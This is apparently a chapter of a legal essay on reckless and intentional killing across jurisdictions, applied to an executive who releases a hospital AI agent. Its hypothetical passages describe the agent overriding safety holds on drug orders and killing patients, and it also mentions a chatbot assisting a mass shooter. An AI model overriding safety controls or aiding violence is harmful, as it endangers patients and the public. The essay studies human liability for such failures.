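New York courts once judged depraved indifference by the circumstances of the killing, whatever the defendant felt about them. In *People v. Register* (1983), a man who had been drinking all night shot someone dead for no apparent reason. The state's highest court held, by four votes to three, that recklessness was the only mental state prosecutors had to prove. "Depraved indifference" meant that the circumstances were dangerous enough to turn manslaughter into murder.

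Prosecutors then began adding a depraved indifference charge to ordinary intentional murders as a fallback. In *People v. Sanchez* (2002), the court upheld such a conviction for a point-blank shooting after an argument. But in *People v. Gonzalez* (2004), it reversed the conviction of a man who had shot his victim ten times, because someone who does that plainly wants the victim dead and is not indifferent. In *People v. Suarez* (2005), it held that depraved indifference can only rarely apply when the defendant attacks a single victim. It defined depraved indifference as an utter disregard for the value of human life, in someone who acts because he "simply doesn't care" whether grievous harm results.

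The court finished the change in *People v Feingold* (2006). Larry Feingold, an administrative law judge, tried to kill himself in his 12th-floor Manhattan apartment. He sealed the door with tape, blew out the pilot lights on his stove, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep. A few hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that heavily damaged several neighbouring apartments. He survived, and no one else was seriously hurt.

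Prosecutors charged Feingold with first-degree reckless endangerment, which in New York requires depraved indifference and a grave risk of death. The statute in Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* makes this crime a felony, unlike the Code's version of endangerment. The trial judge found that Feingold had been extremely reckless, but that he was depressed and absorbed in his own troubles and had no "lack of regard for the lives of others". The judge convicted him anyway because he thought *Register* required it.

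Judge George Bundy Smith, writing for the majority, held that depraved indifference is itself a culpable mental state and that *Register* was no longer good law. Because the trial judge had found that Feingold lacked that state of mind, the court reduced the conviction to second-degree reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour. The New York Sun's *High Court Rules State of Mind Must Be Proved* reported the vote as four to three. Judge Carmen Ciparick, dissenting, thought that failing even to consider the neighbours could itself establish depraved indifference.

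Nobody disputed that Feingold had recklessly endangered a building full of people, but he escaped liability for the more serious offence because of his reason for disregarding the danger. The New York Courts' model jury instruction now quotes *Suarez* for the point that creating a risk of death, "however grave or substantial", is not enough to turn reckless homicide into murder.

The rule also protects people whose reasons are foolish. One day after *Feingold*, the same court decided *People v Swinton*, in which a couple had nearly starved their baby on a strict vegan diet. The court found enough evidence of recklessness but not of depraved indifference, and reduced the parents' convictions from first-degree to third-degree assault. *Swinton* is a useful precedent for a company whose managers sincerely but wrongly believe their product is good for its users.

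*Feingold* may still protect fewer defendants than it seems to. Smith wrote that the court could have upheld the conviction if the trial judge had announced a guilty verdict without giving reasons, because a factfinder could infer depravity from the circumstances. Juries normally give no reasons. A jury that disliked an executive could draw the same inference, and the defence would have to persuade an appeal court that no rational jury could have done so.

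### Murder charges against people running a business

These cases involve guns, dogs, cars and gas. Prosecutors have seldom charged a business decision as murder, and their best-known conviction was later overturned.

Film Recovery Systems extracted silver from used X-ray film at a plant in Elk Grove Village, Illinois. Workers soaked chipped film in large open vats of water and sodium cyanide. Nobody told them they were working with cyanide or that the fumes could harm them. The ventilation was poor, and the company gave them no safety instruction or adequate protective clothing. Workers suffered headaches, dizziness and vomiting. On 10 February 1983, Stefan Golab was stirring one of the tanks with a rake when he became faint. He went to the lunchroom, began trembling and foaming at the mouth, and lost consciousness. The medical examiner found that he had died of cyanide poisoning.

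A grand jury indicted five men for murder. One was in Utah, and Illinois could not extradite him. The other four were tried in 1985 by a judge without a jury. He acquitted one and convicted the three who ran the plant, Steven O'Neil, Charles Kirschbaum and Daniel Rodriguez, of murder, sentencing each to 25 years in prison. He also convicted them of reckless conduct towards 14 other workers, and convicted Film Recovery and a sister company of involuntary manslaughter. The Los Angeles Times' *On-the-Job Murder Convictions Voided* (1990) described the case as probably the first in which corporate officers had been convicted of murder over a death at work.

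An Illinois appellate court reversed all the convictions in January 1990 because the verdicts were inconsistent, not because it thought business decisions could not be murder. Illinois law treated knowledge and recklessness as mutually exclusive. The trial judge had found that the three men knowingly created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm, which made them guilty of murder, but also that the same conduct was merely reckless towards the other workers. The companies' manslaughter convictions had a similar flaw, since the companies could be guilty only through their managers. The appellate court ordered a new trial and held that the evidence was sufficient to support one. In 1993 the three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. O'Neil was sentenced to three years in prison and Kirschbaum to two.

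The case is an imperfect precedent for extreme indifference because the Illinois murder charge depended on knowledge of a strong probability of harm. It is still the best guide to the facts that can make a workplace death look like murder. The three men ran a plant where people were visibly ill, and the workers could not protect themselves from a poison nobody had told them about. The legal defect that invalidated the verdicts would be less of a problem under the Model Penal Code, which does not treat knowledge and recklessness as mutually exclusive.

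California prosecutors chose a lesser charge for a much larger disaster. In November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission tower, and a live power line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. KPBS reported that it would pay the maximum fine of $3.5 million, plus $500,000 towards the investigation. The district attorney, Michael Ramsey, did not charge an 85th death because he could not prove that PG&E had caused it.

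The district attorney's report, attached to *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification* (Long, 2020), describes the warnings PG&E had received. The company's own laboratory had examined similar worn hooks in 1987. Consultants advised more thorough inspection of the oldest towers, but the company essentially ignored them; a senior director later explained that their data were unreliable. Five months before the fire, the laboratory estimated that the plates from which such hooks hang last 97 to 100 years, and the hook that broke was at least 97 years old.

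The report accuses PG&E of "callous disregard" for the county's citizens, close to the language that Pennsylvania's judges used to define malice in *Malone*. But involuntary manslaughter in California requires only criminal negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have known, while murder would have required a defendant who actually appreciated the danger to life. Ramsey's office could not find enough evidence even for manslaughter against any individual. Apparently nobody had noticed the wear on this hook, and committees had made many of the decisions, some of them decades earlier. PG&E itself also admitted recklessly causing a fire, so proving the company's awareness was not the only obstacle to a more serious charge. A murder conviction would probably have added little except stigma, since a company cannot go to prison.

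Large AI companies divide up work much as PG&E did, but an agent's failures can be much easier to see than wear on one hook among thousands. A start-up whose three founders read every incident report would be more like Film Recovery.

### Ignored warnings and real safety work

A prosecutor could make a serious argument for murder liability in some AI deployments. *Suarez* moved New York's doctrine away from attacks on one person and towards dangers to strangers. The drafters of the state's penal law gave the examples of shooting into a crowd, leaving a time bomb in a public place and opening the lions' cage at the zoo. *Throwing Objects Off Balcony Evinces Depraved Indifference* (New York Appellate Digest, 2013) describes a case in which an appeal court upheld a first-degree reckless endangerment conviction against a man who threw bottles and plates from a 26th-floor hotel balcony onto Seventh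 Avenue during the morning rush hour. A company that releases a dangerous agent to thousands of users also endangers strangers.

A murder charge based on recklessness would also avoid the need to prove knowledge or wilfulness. Just Security identifies a difficulty with offences that require such proof, because the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers.

Warnings strengthen the argument because a person who goes ahead after several of them looks less like someone who misjudged a risk. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies by letter for better safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan gun violence. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that the letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas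 linked to AI chats. After a future shooting, the recipients will find it harder to claim that nobody had raised the problem. However, these letters addressed a whole industry and are far less specific than a veterinarian's letter about two particular dogs.

A profit motive adds less to the case for extreme indifference than its prominence in public debate suggests, because every business wants to make money, including the careful ones. Baker accuses AI companies of failing to control a product they know to be dangerous, and jurors may well be angrier at someone who took a risk for money. But the motive is strong evidence only when it explains a particular choice, such as refusing a cheap safeguard because it would delay a bonus.

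The defence would reply that a company that tests its agents, employs safety staff and fixes faults cannot be utterly indifferent to human life. That reply is very strong in New York, since even one sincere precaution is evidence that the defendant cared to some extent. It is weaker in California, where a person can worry about a danger and still consciously disregard it. Alaska's courts fall between the two. *Neitzel v. State* (1982) concerned a drunk man who shot his girlfriend, possibly while seeing how close he could fire without hitting her. The court said jurors should weigh the social utility of the conduct, the size of the risk, the defendant's knowledge of it, and any precautions the defendant took.

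Testing can therefore either lower or raise a company's exposure to a murder charge. It produces evidence that the company cared about the danger to life, which matters most in New York, and evidence that it knew of that danger, which matters most in California. This is a poor reason to stop testing, because acting on the results reduces the danger.

The reply also depends on who did the safety work and which risks it addressed. If engineers test an agent carefully and an executive rejects their advice, their diligence is not evidence of the executive's concern. A company might spend millions on preventing its models from helping terrorists and nothing on fixing a known fault in how they release drugs to patients. A jury could fairly conclude that its managers cared about human life in general but not about those patients.

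As with ordinary recklessness, the AI agent's attitude is irrelevant. The Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* discusses a chatbot whose output expressed indifference to the consequences of helping a mass shooter, and concludes that prosecutors can only look for the humans behind the system.

### When the hospital executive could face a murder charge

On the original facts, a murder charge against the hospital executive would probably fail in New York. The executive released an agent for a useful purpose, after the company had tested it, and relied on nurses to catch its mistakes. Relying on them was a bad decision given what the memo predicted, but it was not the decision of someone who did not care whether patients died.

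The case is closer in California. The executive knew from the memo that the release endangered patients' lives, and *Knoller* requires no awareness of a high probability of death, so a prosecutor could at least bring the charge. The defence would argue that an agent that handles 4,999 of 5,000 orders without a death is not dangerous to life in the way a speeding drunk driver is, and that the executive had weighed the risk to patients, however badly. Most prosecutors would probably settle for manslaughter.

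Suppose instead that an investigation traces the patient's death in month five to the agent. The sign-off is now ready, and an engineer offers to switch it on that afternoon. The executive refuses because it would slow down orders. Even if the nurses keep catching half of the unsafe orders, the chance of another death in the next seven months is about 44%, compared with about 6% with the sign-off. If a second patient dies, the executive is in much the same position as the driver in *Watson*, who sped off again after a frightening warning. The murder charge would concern the second patient, because the executive's knowledge when the first one died was less damning. Such a charge is plausible in California, but in New York the defence could still point to the nurses' checks.

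Now suppose that the executive also assures the hospitals that the agent cannot override a safety hold, so the nurses stop checking for overrides. Without their checks, the company expects two deaths a year, and the chance of at least one in the next seven months rises to about 69%. The executive has refused a safeguard that costs almost nothing and has disabled the only other one by lying about the danger, much as the managers at Film Recovery left their workers ignorant of the cyanide. The defence can no longer point to any precaution as evidence of concern, and a New York jury could infer that the executive did not care whether patients lived or died.

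## The case that accepting a likely death is intent: dolus eventualis

An American prosecutor has to prove something extra, such as extreme indifference to human life, to turn a reckless killing into murder. Under German law, by contrast, the killing was intentional if the hospital executive foresaw that a patient might die and accepted it, however much the executive regretted it. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands, South Africa and Brazil apply versions of the same rule, though judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly rejected it.

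Supporters of the rule argue that a careless person misjudges a danger, while someone who faces the prospect of a death and goes ahead anyway has decided that the goal is worth more than the victim's life. The main objection is that many such people hoped nobody would die, and a court can hardly tell them apart from people who trusted that nobody would. In Germany, confusing the two can greatly change the sentence, because negligent killing carries at most five years in prison, while five years is ordinarily the minimum for an intentional killing.

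### What it means to accept a death

Foresight is the simpler of the doctrine's two parts. German courts require the defendant to have recognised that death was possible and not entirely remote, but the defendant need not have thought it likely.

Scholars have argued for more than a century about what acceptance consists of. *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, Gaakeer's chapter on automated driving and criminal law, uses the legal scholar Greg Taylor's wording, which requires that the defendant approved of the possible result or became reconciled to it, and did not earnestly rely on its not happening. German courts have traditionally used the word "approval", but in ordinary language a person who approves of a death is content with it, and few people who take deadly risks for money or convenience are content when somebody dies. In the 1930s Karl Engisch treated indifference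 as the mark of intent, which comes close to New York's later test of a killer who "simply doesn't care". That theory suits callous defendants but works badly for someone who worries about the victims and goes ahead anyway.

Many German scholars therefore ask whether the defendant took the danger seriously and resigned themselves to it. Under this test, a defendant who worried about the danger but went ahead anyway has intent, because worrying about a danger means taking it seriously. But an executive who dismisses every warning may never take the danger seriously, and so may be guilty only of negligence.

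In the 1980s Wolfgang Frisch proposed removing attitude from the test for intent. As Gaakeer explains the theory, a person acts intentionally if they realise that their conduct creates a legally unacceptable risk. Taylor's example is a driver who overtakes on a blind corner. She knows that she is creating a danger beyond the ordinary risks of the road, so she acts intentionally whether she hopes to avoid a crash or is indifferent to one. German intent would then cover nearly everything that is reckless under the Code. Gaakeer points out that if foresight of an abstract risk is enough, the line between negligence and dolus eventualis blurs and the law moves towards strict liability.

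The best-known test is a thought experiment by the German jurist Reinhard Frank, which Gentile (2013), in *«Se io avessi previsto tutto questo…»*, traces to an 1890 essay. Suppose the defendant had known for certain that the death would follow. The killing was intentional if the defendant would still have acted, and not otherwise. Frank later added a second formula based on what the defendant actually thought, namely "whatever happens, I will act." D'Agostino, in *Accettazione del rischio ed evento collaterale nell'ottica del bilanciamento*, regards the thought experiment as an extreme version of the theories based on will.

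An old textbook example shows the weakness of Frank's formula. A man bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand, and he hits the girl. He would not have fired if he had been certain of hitting her, because he would have lost the bet. Under the formula he is therefore merely negligent, even if he cared nothing for her. By the same reasoning, almost any business that loses money when a customer dies would lack intent.

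In *Il dilemma del dolo eventuale*, Aimi (2014) defends a balancing theory that has been influential in Italy. The defendant must have weighed the possible death against the goal and accepted it for the sake of that goal. Unlike Frank's formula, this theory concerns a decision the defendant actually made. Judges still have to infer the defendant's state of mind from outward facts, whichever theory they prefer.

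### The leather strap and the Berlin street race

In 1955 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case that still shapes the doctrine. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They considered throttling him with a leather strap until he passed out, but chose to stun him with a sandbag instead because the strap might kill him. The sandbag burst, and they then used the strap after all, pulling it tight until he stopped moving. When they began to fear he was dead, they tried and failed to revive him.

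The court upheld their murder convictions. It held that people can approve of a result in the legal sense even if it is unwelcome, as long as they reconcile themselves to it for the sake of a goal they cannot otherwise reach. The robbers' earlier caution counted against them because it proved they knew the strap could kill. A company leaves similar evidence if it first insists on a safeguard because a system could kill, and then drops the safeguard to meet a deadline.

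The same court has often been reluctant to find intent to kill. Dova (2015) describes a settled line of decisions that insist on the element of will and tend to narrow such intent. For years the judges referred to an "inhibition threshold," meaning that people have a strong natural reluctance to kill, so even extremely dangerous conduct does not by itself prove that they accepted a death. In 2012 the court explained that the phrase is only a reminder to weigh all the evidence carefully, including how dangerous the conduct was, how the defendant carried it out, and what they thought and wanted.

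Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men raced along the Kurfürstendamm, a shopping street in Berlin, running several red lights. One of them was doing at least 160 kilometres an hour when he hit a car crossing on green, killing its 69-year-old driver. A Berlin court convicted both racers of murder in 2017.

The Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdicts in March 2018. The trial court had found that the racers accepted a death only as they entered the last junction, when neither could still avoid the crash. Intent has to accompany the conduct that causes the death, and by then that conduct was over. Gaakeer calls this ground technical, but it matters for anyone who launches an automated system. As with recklessness, an executive who discovers a lethal fault only after releasing an agent can be guilty only for decisions made after the discovery.

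The trial court had also dealt too quickly with the danger to the drivers themselves. A crash at that speed could have killed them too, and someone who expects to die if a gamble fails usually believes that it will succeed. The trial court reasoned that the drivers felt as safe as if in a tank, but the Federal Court of Justice found no adequate evidence for this.

At the second trial, a different panel found that the driver who hit the car had accepted a fatal crash while he could still have braked. He was determined to win, and he expected to hit the side of another car with the front of his own, which is much more dangerous for the other driver. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction and life sentence in June 2020. Danger to oneself is therefore evidence of trust in a good outcome, but other evidence can outweigh it. The Federal Court quashed the second racer's conviction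 because nothing proved that the two had jointly decided to risk a death. A Berlin court convicted him of attempted murder in 2021.

An executive usually faces no physical danger from the company's AI agent, so cannot use the racers' best argument. Courts can also find intent in a boardroom decision. In the leather spray case, decided in 1990, the managers of a German company had received reports that its shoe-care sprays were making customers seriously ill. At a special meeting in May 1981, they decided against a recall and relied on better warnings on the cans. The Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions for intentionally injuring customers who fell ill after that meeting. However, a court will more readily infer that a manager accepted customers' illness than their deaths.

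### ThyssenKrupp and the price of a fire

The closest precedent for the hospital executive comes from Italy. Early on 6 December 2007, a fire broke out on line 5 of the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin. As workers tried to put it out, a hydraulic pipe burst and sprayed them with burning oil, killing seven of them.

The company was about to close the plant and move its equipment to Terni, in central Italy. After a serious fire at a sister plant in Germany in 2006, the group had set aside money for fire protection. Harald Espenhahn, chief executive of the Italian company, postponed the spending on line 5 until after the move. The line had no automatic fire suppression system. Small fires were common, and workers had to fight them by hand.

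In April 2011 a Turin court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide and sentenced him to 16 and a half years in prison. The court concluded that he had accepted the possibility of a deadly fire in order to save money. It convicted five other managers of negligent homicide with foresight of the result, the Italian form of conscious negligence.

An appeal court reduced his conviction to the same negligent offence in February 2013, and his sentence to ten years. It reasoned that a disaster would cost the company far more than fire protection, so an experienced manager would not have accepted one to save that money. Piva, in *“Tesi” e “antitesi” sul dolo eventuale nel caso ThyssenKrupp*, contrasts the trial court's unreasonable hope with the appeal court's reasonable doubt. The economic argument resembles the argument that a street racer would not accept a crash because it would endanger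 him too. It is weaker, because companies often take risks that turn out to be bad for them, and a manager who expects to leave may not suffer the loss.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, agreed in April 2014 that the crime was negligent. It rejected the common formula that dolus eventualis means accepting a risk. The court reasoned that mishandling a known risk is typical of negligence, and that treating it as intent would turn homicide into an offence of creating danger. For intent, the defendant must have clearly pictured the harmful event, weighed it against the goal, and consciously accepted it as a possible result of pursuing that goal. Unresolved doubt about whether the event will happen does not by itself establish intent.

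The court then set out the evidence from which judges can infer this decision:

- the way the defendant acted, which in violent crimes includes the weapon and the number of blows
- how far the conduct fell short of the required care
- the defendant's personality, history and past experience
- how long the conduct lasted and whether the defendant repeated it
- what the defendant did afterwards
- the defendant's purpose, and whether the death made sense as a price for achieving it
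- how probable the death seemed to the defendant
- whether the event would also have harmed the defendant
- whether the underlying activity was lawful
- the reasons for any optimism, though optimism itself counts for little
- whether the defendant would have gone ahead even if certain of the death

The last of these is Frank's formula. The court considered it practically decisive when the evidence reliably establishes the answer, but accepted that often nobody can know the answer, perhaps not even the defendant. It left the list open and told judges to find conscious negligence if doubt remains.

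A defendant's past experience can count for or against a finding of intent. The court mentioned a woman who infected a partner with HIV after an earlier partner had died of it, and contrasted her with a skilled knife thrower who is confident because he has made a thousand safe throws. A company whose agent has safely handled a million orders resembles the knife thrower, but the comparison may no longer hold once a patient has died.

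Several facts favoured Espenhahn. The group was running a determined campaign against fire, and nothing suggested that he had deliberately defied it. Local managers had the plant cleaned up before his visits, which gave him a false picture of its condition. He seems to have believed that workers would control the small fires as they always had, though he was seriously at fault for believing it. His final Italian sentence was nine years and eight months. He was in Germany by then, and a court there converted the sentence to five years, the German maximum for negligent killing.

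### The Dutch requirement of a considerable chance

Dutch law calls dolus eventualis *voorwaardelijk opzet*, or conditional intent, and adds a threshold of probability. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands set out the test in 2003, in a case about a man who knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex. A defendant must knowingly accept a considerable chance that the result will occur. Someone who knows of that chance but assumes the result will not occur is only negligent.

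A graver possible result does not lower the threshold for a considerable chance. In a 2005 case, also about HIV, the court held that unprotected sex does not normally create a considerable chance of infection, although it is plainly dangerous and infection is a grave harm. The risk from a single act is usually around one per cent or less. In 2018 the court described a considerable chance as a real possibility that is not unlikely in the circumstances, but it has never set a percentage.

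Judges can infer acceptance from the outward appearance of the conduct. Some acts, such as firing at someone's chest, are so clearly directed at a result that, without evidence to the contrary, the defendant must have accepted it. Approving a software release is not such an act, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the defendant knew and said.

Danger to oneself can be evidence that one did not accept a likely death. Gaakeer describes a 1996 case in which a man driving at twice the speed limit hit another car and killed the five people in it. The Supreme Court considered him extremely negligent but did not find that he had intended the deaths, because he had not consciously accepted that he might be killed himself. He had also broken off several earlier attempts to overtake, which suggested that he was trying to avoid a crash.

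### A level crossing, a locked door and a nightclub

South African courts apply the two-part test to drivers in much the same way. In August 2010 Jacob Humphreys was taking 14 children to school in a minibus near Cape Town. At a level crossing, the warning lights were flashing, the barriers were down and cars were waiting. He overtook the cars and drove onto the track, where a train hit the minibus and killed ten of the children. A trial court convicted him of murder and sentenced him to 20 years.

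In *S v Humphreys* (2013), the Supreme Court of Appeal replaced the murder convictions with culpable homicide, the South African offence of negligent killing, and reduced the sentence to eight years. The court accepted that Humphreys had foreseen that children might die. But he would probably have died too, and nothing suggested that he valued his own life less than other people do. He had also crossed the same way at least twice before without an accident, so he probably thought he could do it again. Those earlier crossings helped him by supporting his claim of confidence, even though they also showed that he habitually took the risk.

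In February 2013 the Paralympic sprinter Oscar Pistorius fired four shots through the locked door of a toilet cubicle at his home and killed his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp. He said he had thought an intruder was inside. The trial judge convicted him of culpable homicide, partly because she accepted that he had not foreseen that he might kill Steenkamp. In December 2015 the Supreme Court of Appeal replaced this with a murder conviction, holding that he must have foreseen the death of whoever was behind the door and had gambled with that person's life. His sentence eventually rose to 13 years and five months.

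The court's point about identity also applies to companies. An executive who foresees that some patient will die can have intent without knowing which patient, just as Pistorius could without knowing who was in the cubicle.

Brazil's penal code treats a crime as intentional if the offender wanted the result or "assumed the risk of producing it". The second phrase covers dolus eventualis and, read literally, comes close to the theory that the Italian court rejected. How courts interpret it also determines who tries the case, because juries in Brazil hear intentional crimes against life and professional judges hear negligent ones.

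The most important example is the fire at the Kiss nightclub in Santa Maria on 27 January 2013, which killed 242 people and injured more than 600. It started when a band's firework hit a ceiling covered in non-compliant acoustic foam, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça aumenta penas de sócios da boate Kiss após analisar recursos* (2026). Prosecutors charged two owners of the club and two members of the band's team with intentional homicide. A state court ruled in 2017 that a jury should not try the case, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2019.

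In December 2021 a jury convicted all four, and the trial judge, Faccini Neto (2021), sentenced them to between 18 and 22.5 years. An appeal court annulled the verdict over procedural errors and ordered a new trial, according to a later filing by the federal prosecution service (MPF) to the Supreme Federal Court. The Supreme Federal Court restored the convictions in 2024. In August 2025 the state court reduced the sentences from about 20 years to about 12, according to Correio Braziliense's *Condenados da Kiss têm penas reduzidas* (2025). In November 2026 the Superior Court of Justice raised the two owners' sentences, and the four terms now range from 11 to 14 years, according to Mazzoco's *Decisão do STJ aumenta penas de dois condenados pela tragédia da boate* (2026).

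The band was performing under the ceiling that caught fire, and its accordionist died. In South Africa, the danger to the musicians themselves might well have defeated the charge of intentional killing against them. Brazilian jurors answer yes-or-no questions and give no reasons, so nobody can say how much weight they gave this danger. A Brazilian defendant therefore has much less to attack on appeal than an Italian chief executive, who could challenge the judges' written reasons about what he was thinking. For a company facing trial after a disaster, this is probably the more worrying feature of Brazilian law.

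### Writers on AI developers and intent

Most writers on AI and criminal law in continental Europe expect negligence to be the main basis for criminal liability. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini discusses human responsibility mainly as a problem of negligence. In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a study of German law, Kızılırmak (2025) explains that scholars at first regarded intentional crimes as exceptional in this field because the people behind the machine, especially manufacturers, very rarely act with deliberate aims.

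That reason is sound for direct intent but incomplete for dolus eventualis, which does not require an aim to cause harm. The better reasons concern whether developers accept the harm. Developers work in a lawful industry, usually test their systems and add safeguards, and normally believe the safeguards will work. Each of these facts supports a claim that they earnestly trusted the harm would not occur. German law may also treat the danger as a permitted risk.

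Kızılırmak does think intent is possible where a company knowingly leaves a fault uncorrected. The example is a chatbot that starts to insult its users. In Germany, insult is a crime only if it is intentional. Once the company learns of the fault, it has a duty to stop the insults, similar to the duty that the manufacturer of a dangerous product has towards its customers. Kızılırmak argues that liability for an intentional crime may arise if the company sees that the insults will inevitably continue and deliberately does nothing, although a court would still have to decide which people in the company are liable.

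Intent is easier to establish in this example than it would be for most deaths, because harm that will inevitably continue is close to certain, and near-certainty is enough for direct intent. But the leather spray managers made the same change at their meeting, from not knowing about the harm to knowing about it and not acting.

*AI and criminal law*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, also treats acceptance as the deciding issue. According to the guide, an operator's control over an AI system is usually easy to prove, since the operator can configure it, retrain it and switch it off. The evidence of acceptance is what the operator knew about how the system fails, what tests and earlier incidents had shown, and what the operator did about it.

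Gaakeer, more cautiously, distinguishes outwardly careless conduct from inner indifference and expects massive disputes over what the evidence proves when automated vehicles crash. A court could wrongly infer that someone accepted a likely death merely because they used a system known to be imperfect. Every AI system is imperfect, so that inference would make everyone in the industry an intentional offender. A sound case needs evidence of a particular danger and of the defendant's decision to accept it.

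### The hospital executive under three tests

The memo is enough to prove foresight under German law, because a 63% chance of a death within a year is far from remote. To prove acceptance, the prosecutor would argue that the executive could not earnestly trust the nurses after reading that they would miss half of the unsafe orders, and could only hope for the best. The executive also turned down a safer method to save two months, a little like the robbers who went back to the strap.

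The defence would answer that the strap was a means of violence, whereas the agent had a lawful and useful purpose. It would add that the nurses were a real, if incomplete, safeguard. The executive might also have sincerely doubted an estimate based on four failures. German judges are cautious about inferring intent to kill, so negligent killing is the more likely result. If the executive refused to switch on the finished sign-off after a first death, a charge of intentional killing over a second death would be much stronger.

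An Italian court would find the executive better informed than Espenhahn was, because nobody had tidied up the evidence and the memo described precisely how a patient could die if the agent overrode a safety hold and a nurse failed to notice. The decision was also calm and deliberate, and the probability was written down. In the executive's favour, the activity was lawful, a death would damage the company, and no one can say whether the executive would have approved the release if certain that a patient would die. Unresolved doubt on that point favours the defendant, so the court would probably find conscious negligence. A refusal to act after the first death would weaken that doubt, because it would be the closest available thing to a real test of Frank's formula.

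In the Netherlands, the outcome could depend on whether the court assesses the risk of a single order or of the approval as a whole. A single order's 1 in 5,000 risk is surely too small to be a considerable chance, so the charge of intentional killing would fail without the court having to consider the executive's attitude. As with recklessness, assessing the whole approval fits this defendant better. That risk was 63% over a year, and the executive would have to explain why they assumed that all would go well, contrary to the memo. A Dutch conviction for intentional killing on the original facts is therefore plausible, though no Dutch court seems to have ruled on a risk spread over so many small decisions.

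The outcomes differ because the countries treat probability differently. In Germany and Italy it is one piece of evidence about the defendant's attitude, so a defendant may have sincerely believed that nothing would happen even when the probability was high. Dutch courts treat it as a separate requirement, and once a prosecutor has met it, a defendant who knew the figure has less room to argue. The Dutch threshold also protects some people whom German law might not. Suppose an executive knows of a 1 in 200 chance of a death and is indifferent to it. A German court could find intent if it considered the risk more than remote, but the chance is probably too small for a Dutch court to do so.

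The name of an offence is a poor guide to its sentence. In England the executive would not be guilty of murder, but the maximum sentence for gross negligence manslaughter is life imprisonment, far higher than the maximum for negligent killing in Germany. The table gives the main penalties for killing one person, before any reduction for mitigating circumstances.

| System | Foresight needed | Attitude needed | Typical proof | Penalty range |
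|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Death is possible and not entirely remote | Reconciled to the death, without earnest trust that it will not happen | Danger of the conduct, motive, reaction to warnings | Intentional killing: 5 to 15 years, or life in the gravest cases and for murder. Negligent: up to 5 years |
| Italy | Death as a clear and concrete prospect | Accepts the death as the price of a goal | The Court of Cassation's indicators | Intentional: 21 to 24 years, or life if aggravated. Negligent: 6 months to 5 years, or 2 to 7 years for breach of workplace safety rules |
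| Netherlands | A considerable chance of death | Knowingly accepts that chance | Outward appearance of the conduct, known failures and incidents | Intentional: up to 25 years, or up to 30 years or life if premeditated. Negligent: up to 2 years, or 4 if reckless |
| South Africa | Death is a real possibility | Reconciled to the death | Inference from the circumstances, including danger to the defendant | Murder: normally at least 15 years, or life if planned. Culpable homicide: at the court's discretion |
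| Brazil | Death is a possible result | Assumes the risk of producing it | Facts put to a jury, which gives no reasons | Intentional: 6 to 20 years, or 12 to 30 if aggravated. Negligent: 1 to 3 years |
| England | Murder: virtual certainty of death or serious injury, unless that was the aim. Gross negligence manslaughter: none | Murder: intent to kill or seriously injure. Gross negligence manslaughter: none | Murder: purpose or near-certainty. Manslaughter: an obvious risk of death and a very bad breach of duty | Murder: mandatory life. Manslaughter: up to life |
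| Model Penal Code | A substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | Manslaughter: conscious disregard. Murder by recklessness: extreme indifference to life | Warnings the defendant received and safeguards the defendant refused | Manslaughter: up to 10 years. Murder: up to life |

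## Recklessness and autonomous weapons in international criminal law

Autonomous weapons are designed to kill, unlike an AI agent that handles drug orders, which kills only if something goes wrong. UN guidance defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Because soldiers in a war may lawfully kill enemy fighters, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon intends people to die but does not necessarily commit a crime. The dispute is over the risk that the weapon kills people who are not lawful targets.

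War crimes are a severe test of the law on recklessness because a commander, unlike the hospital executive, cannot say that nobody was supposed to die. Commanders also usually know that civilians die by mistake in almost every large military operation, and judges have to decide when taking that risk becomes a crime. For most crimes, the International Criminal Court requires a higher degree of fault than German or American courts do for murder.

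### Article 30 and virtual certainty

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires the prosecutor to prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Article 30 does not mention risk, and these two alternatives roughly match purpose and knowledge in the Model Penal Code.

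The Court's judges nevertheless at first read dolus eventualis into it. In January 2007 a pre-trial chamber had to decide whether Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, should stand trial for recruiting and using child soldiers. It held that if the risk of a result was substantial, judges could infer that the suspect accepted the result from his decision to go ahead. If the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly accepted the result.

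Another pre-trial chamber rejected this reading in June 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. The judges pointed out that the drafters had written that a consequence "will" occur when they could have written "may", and concluded that a person who does not want a consequence must foresee it as a virtual certainty. The judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012 followed the *Bemba* decision, and the Court's Appeals Chamber endorsed the same standard in 2014. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) cites an even stricter formula from another trial that year, under which it must be nearly impossible for the person to foresee that the consequence will not occur.

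Article 30 of the Rome Statute leaves little room for dolus eventualis. The 2012 *Lubanga* judgment discussed awareness of a risk but added that a low risk would not be enough. A minority of scholars still argue that Article 30 covers some conscious risk-taking. The phrase "unless otherwise provided" is more promising for prosecutors, because it allows the definition of a particular crime to set a lower standard. But the war crime that best fits a misdirected weapon is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and that wording suggests a high standard.

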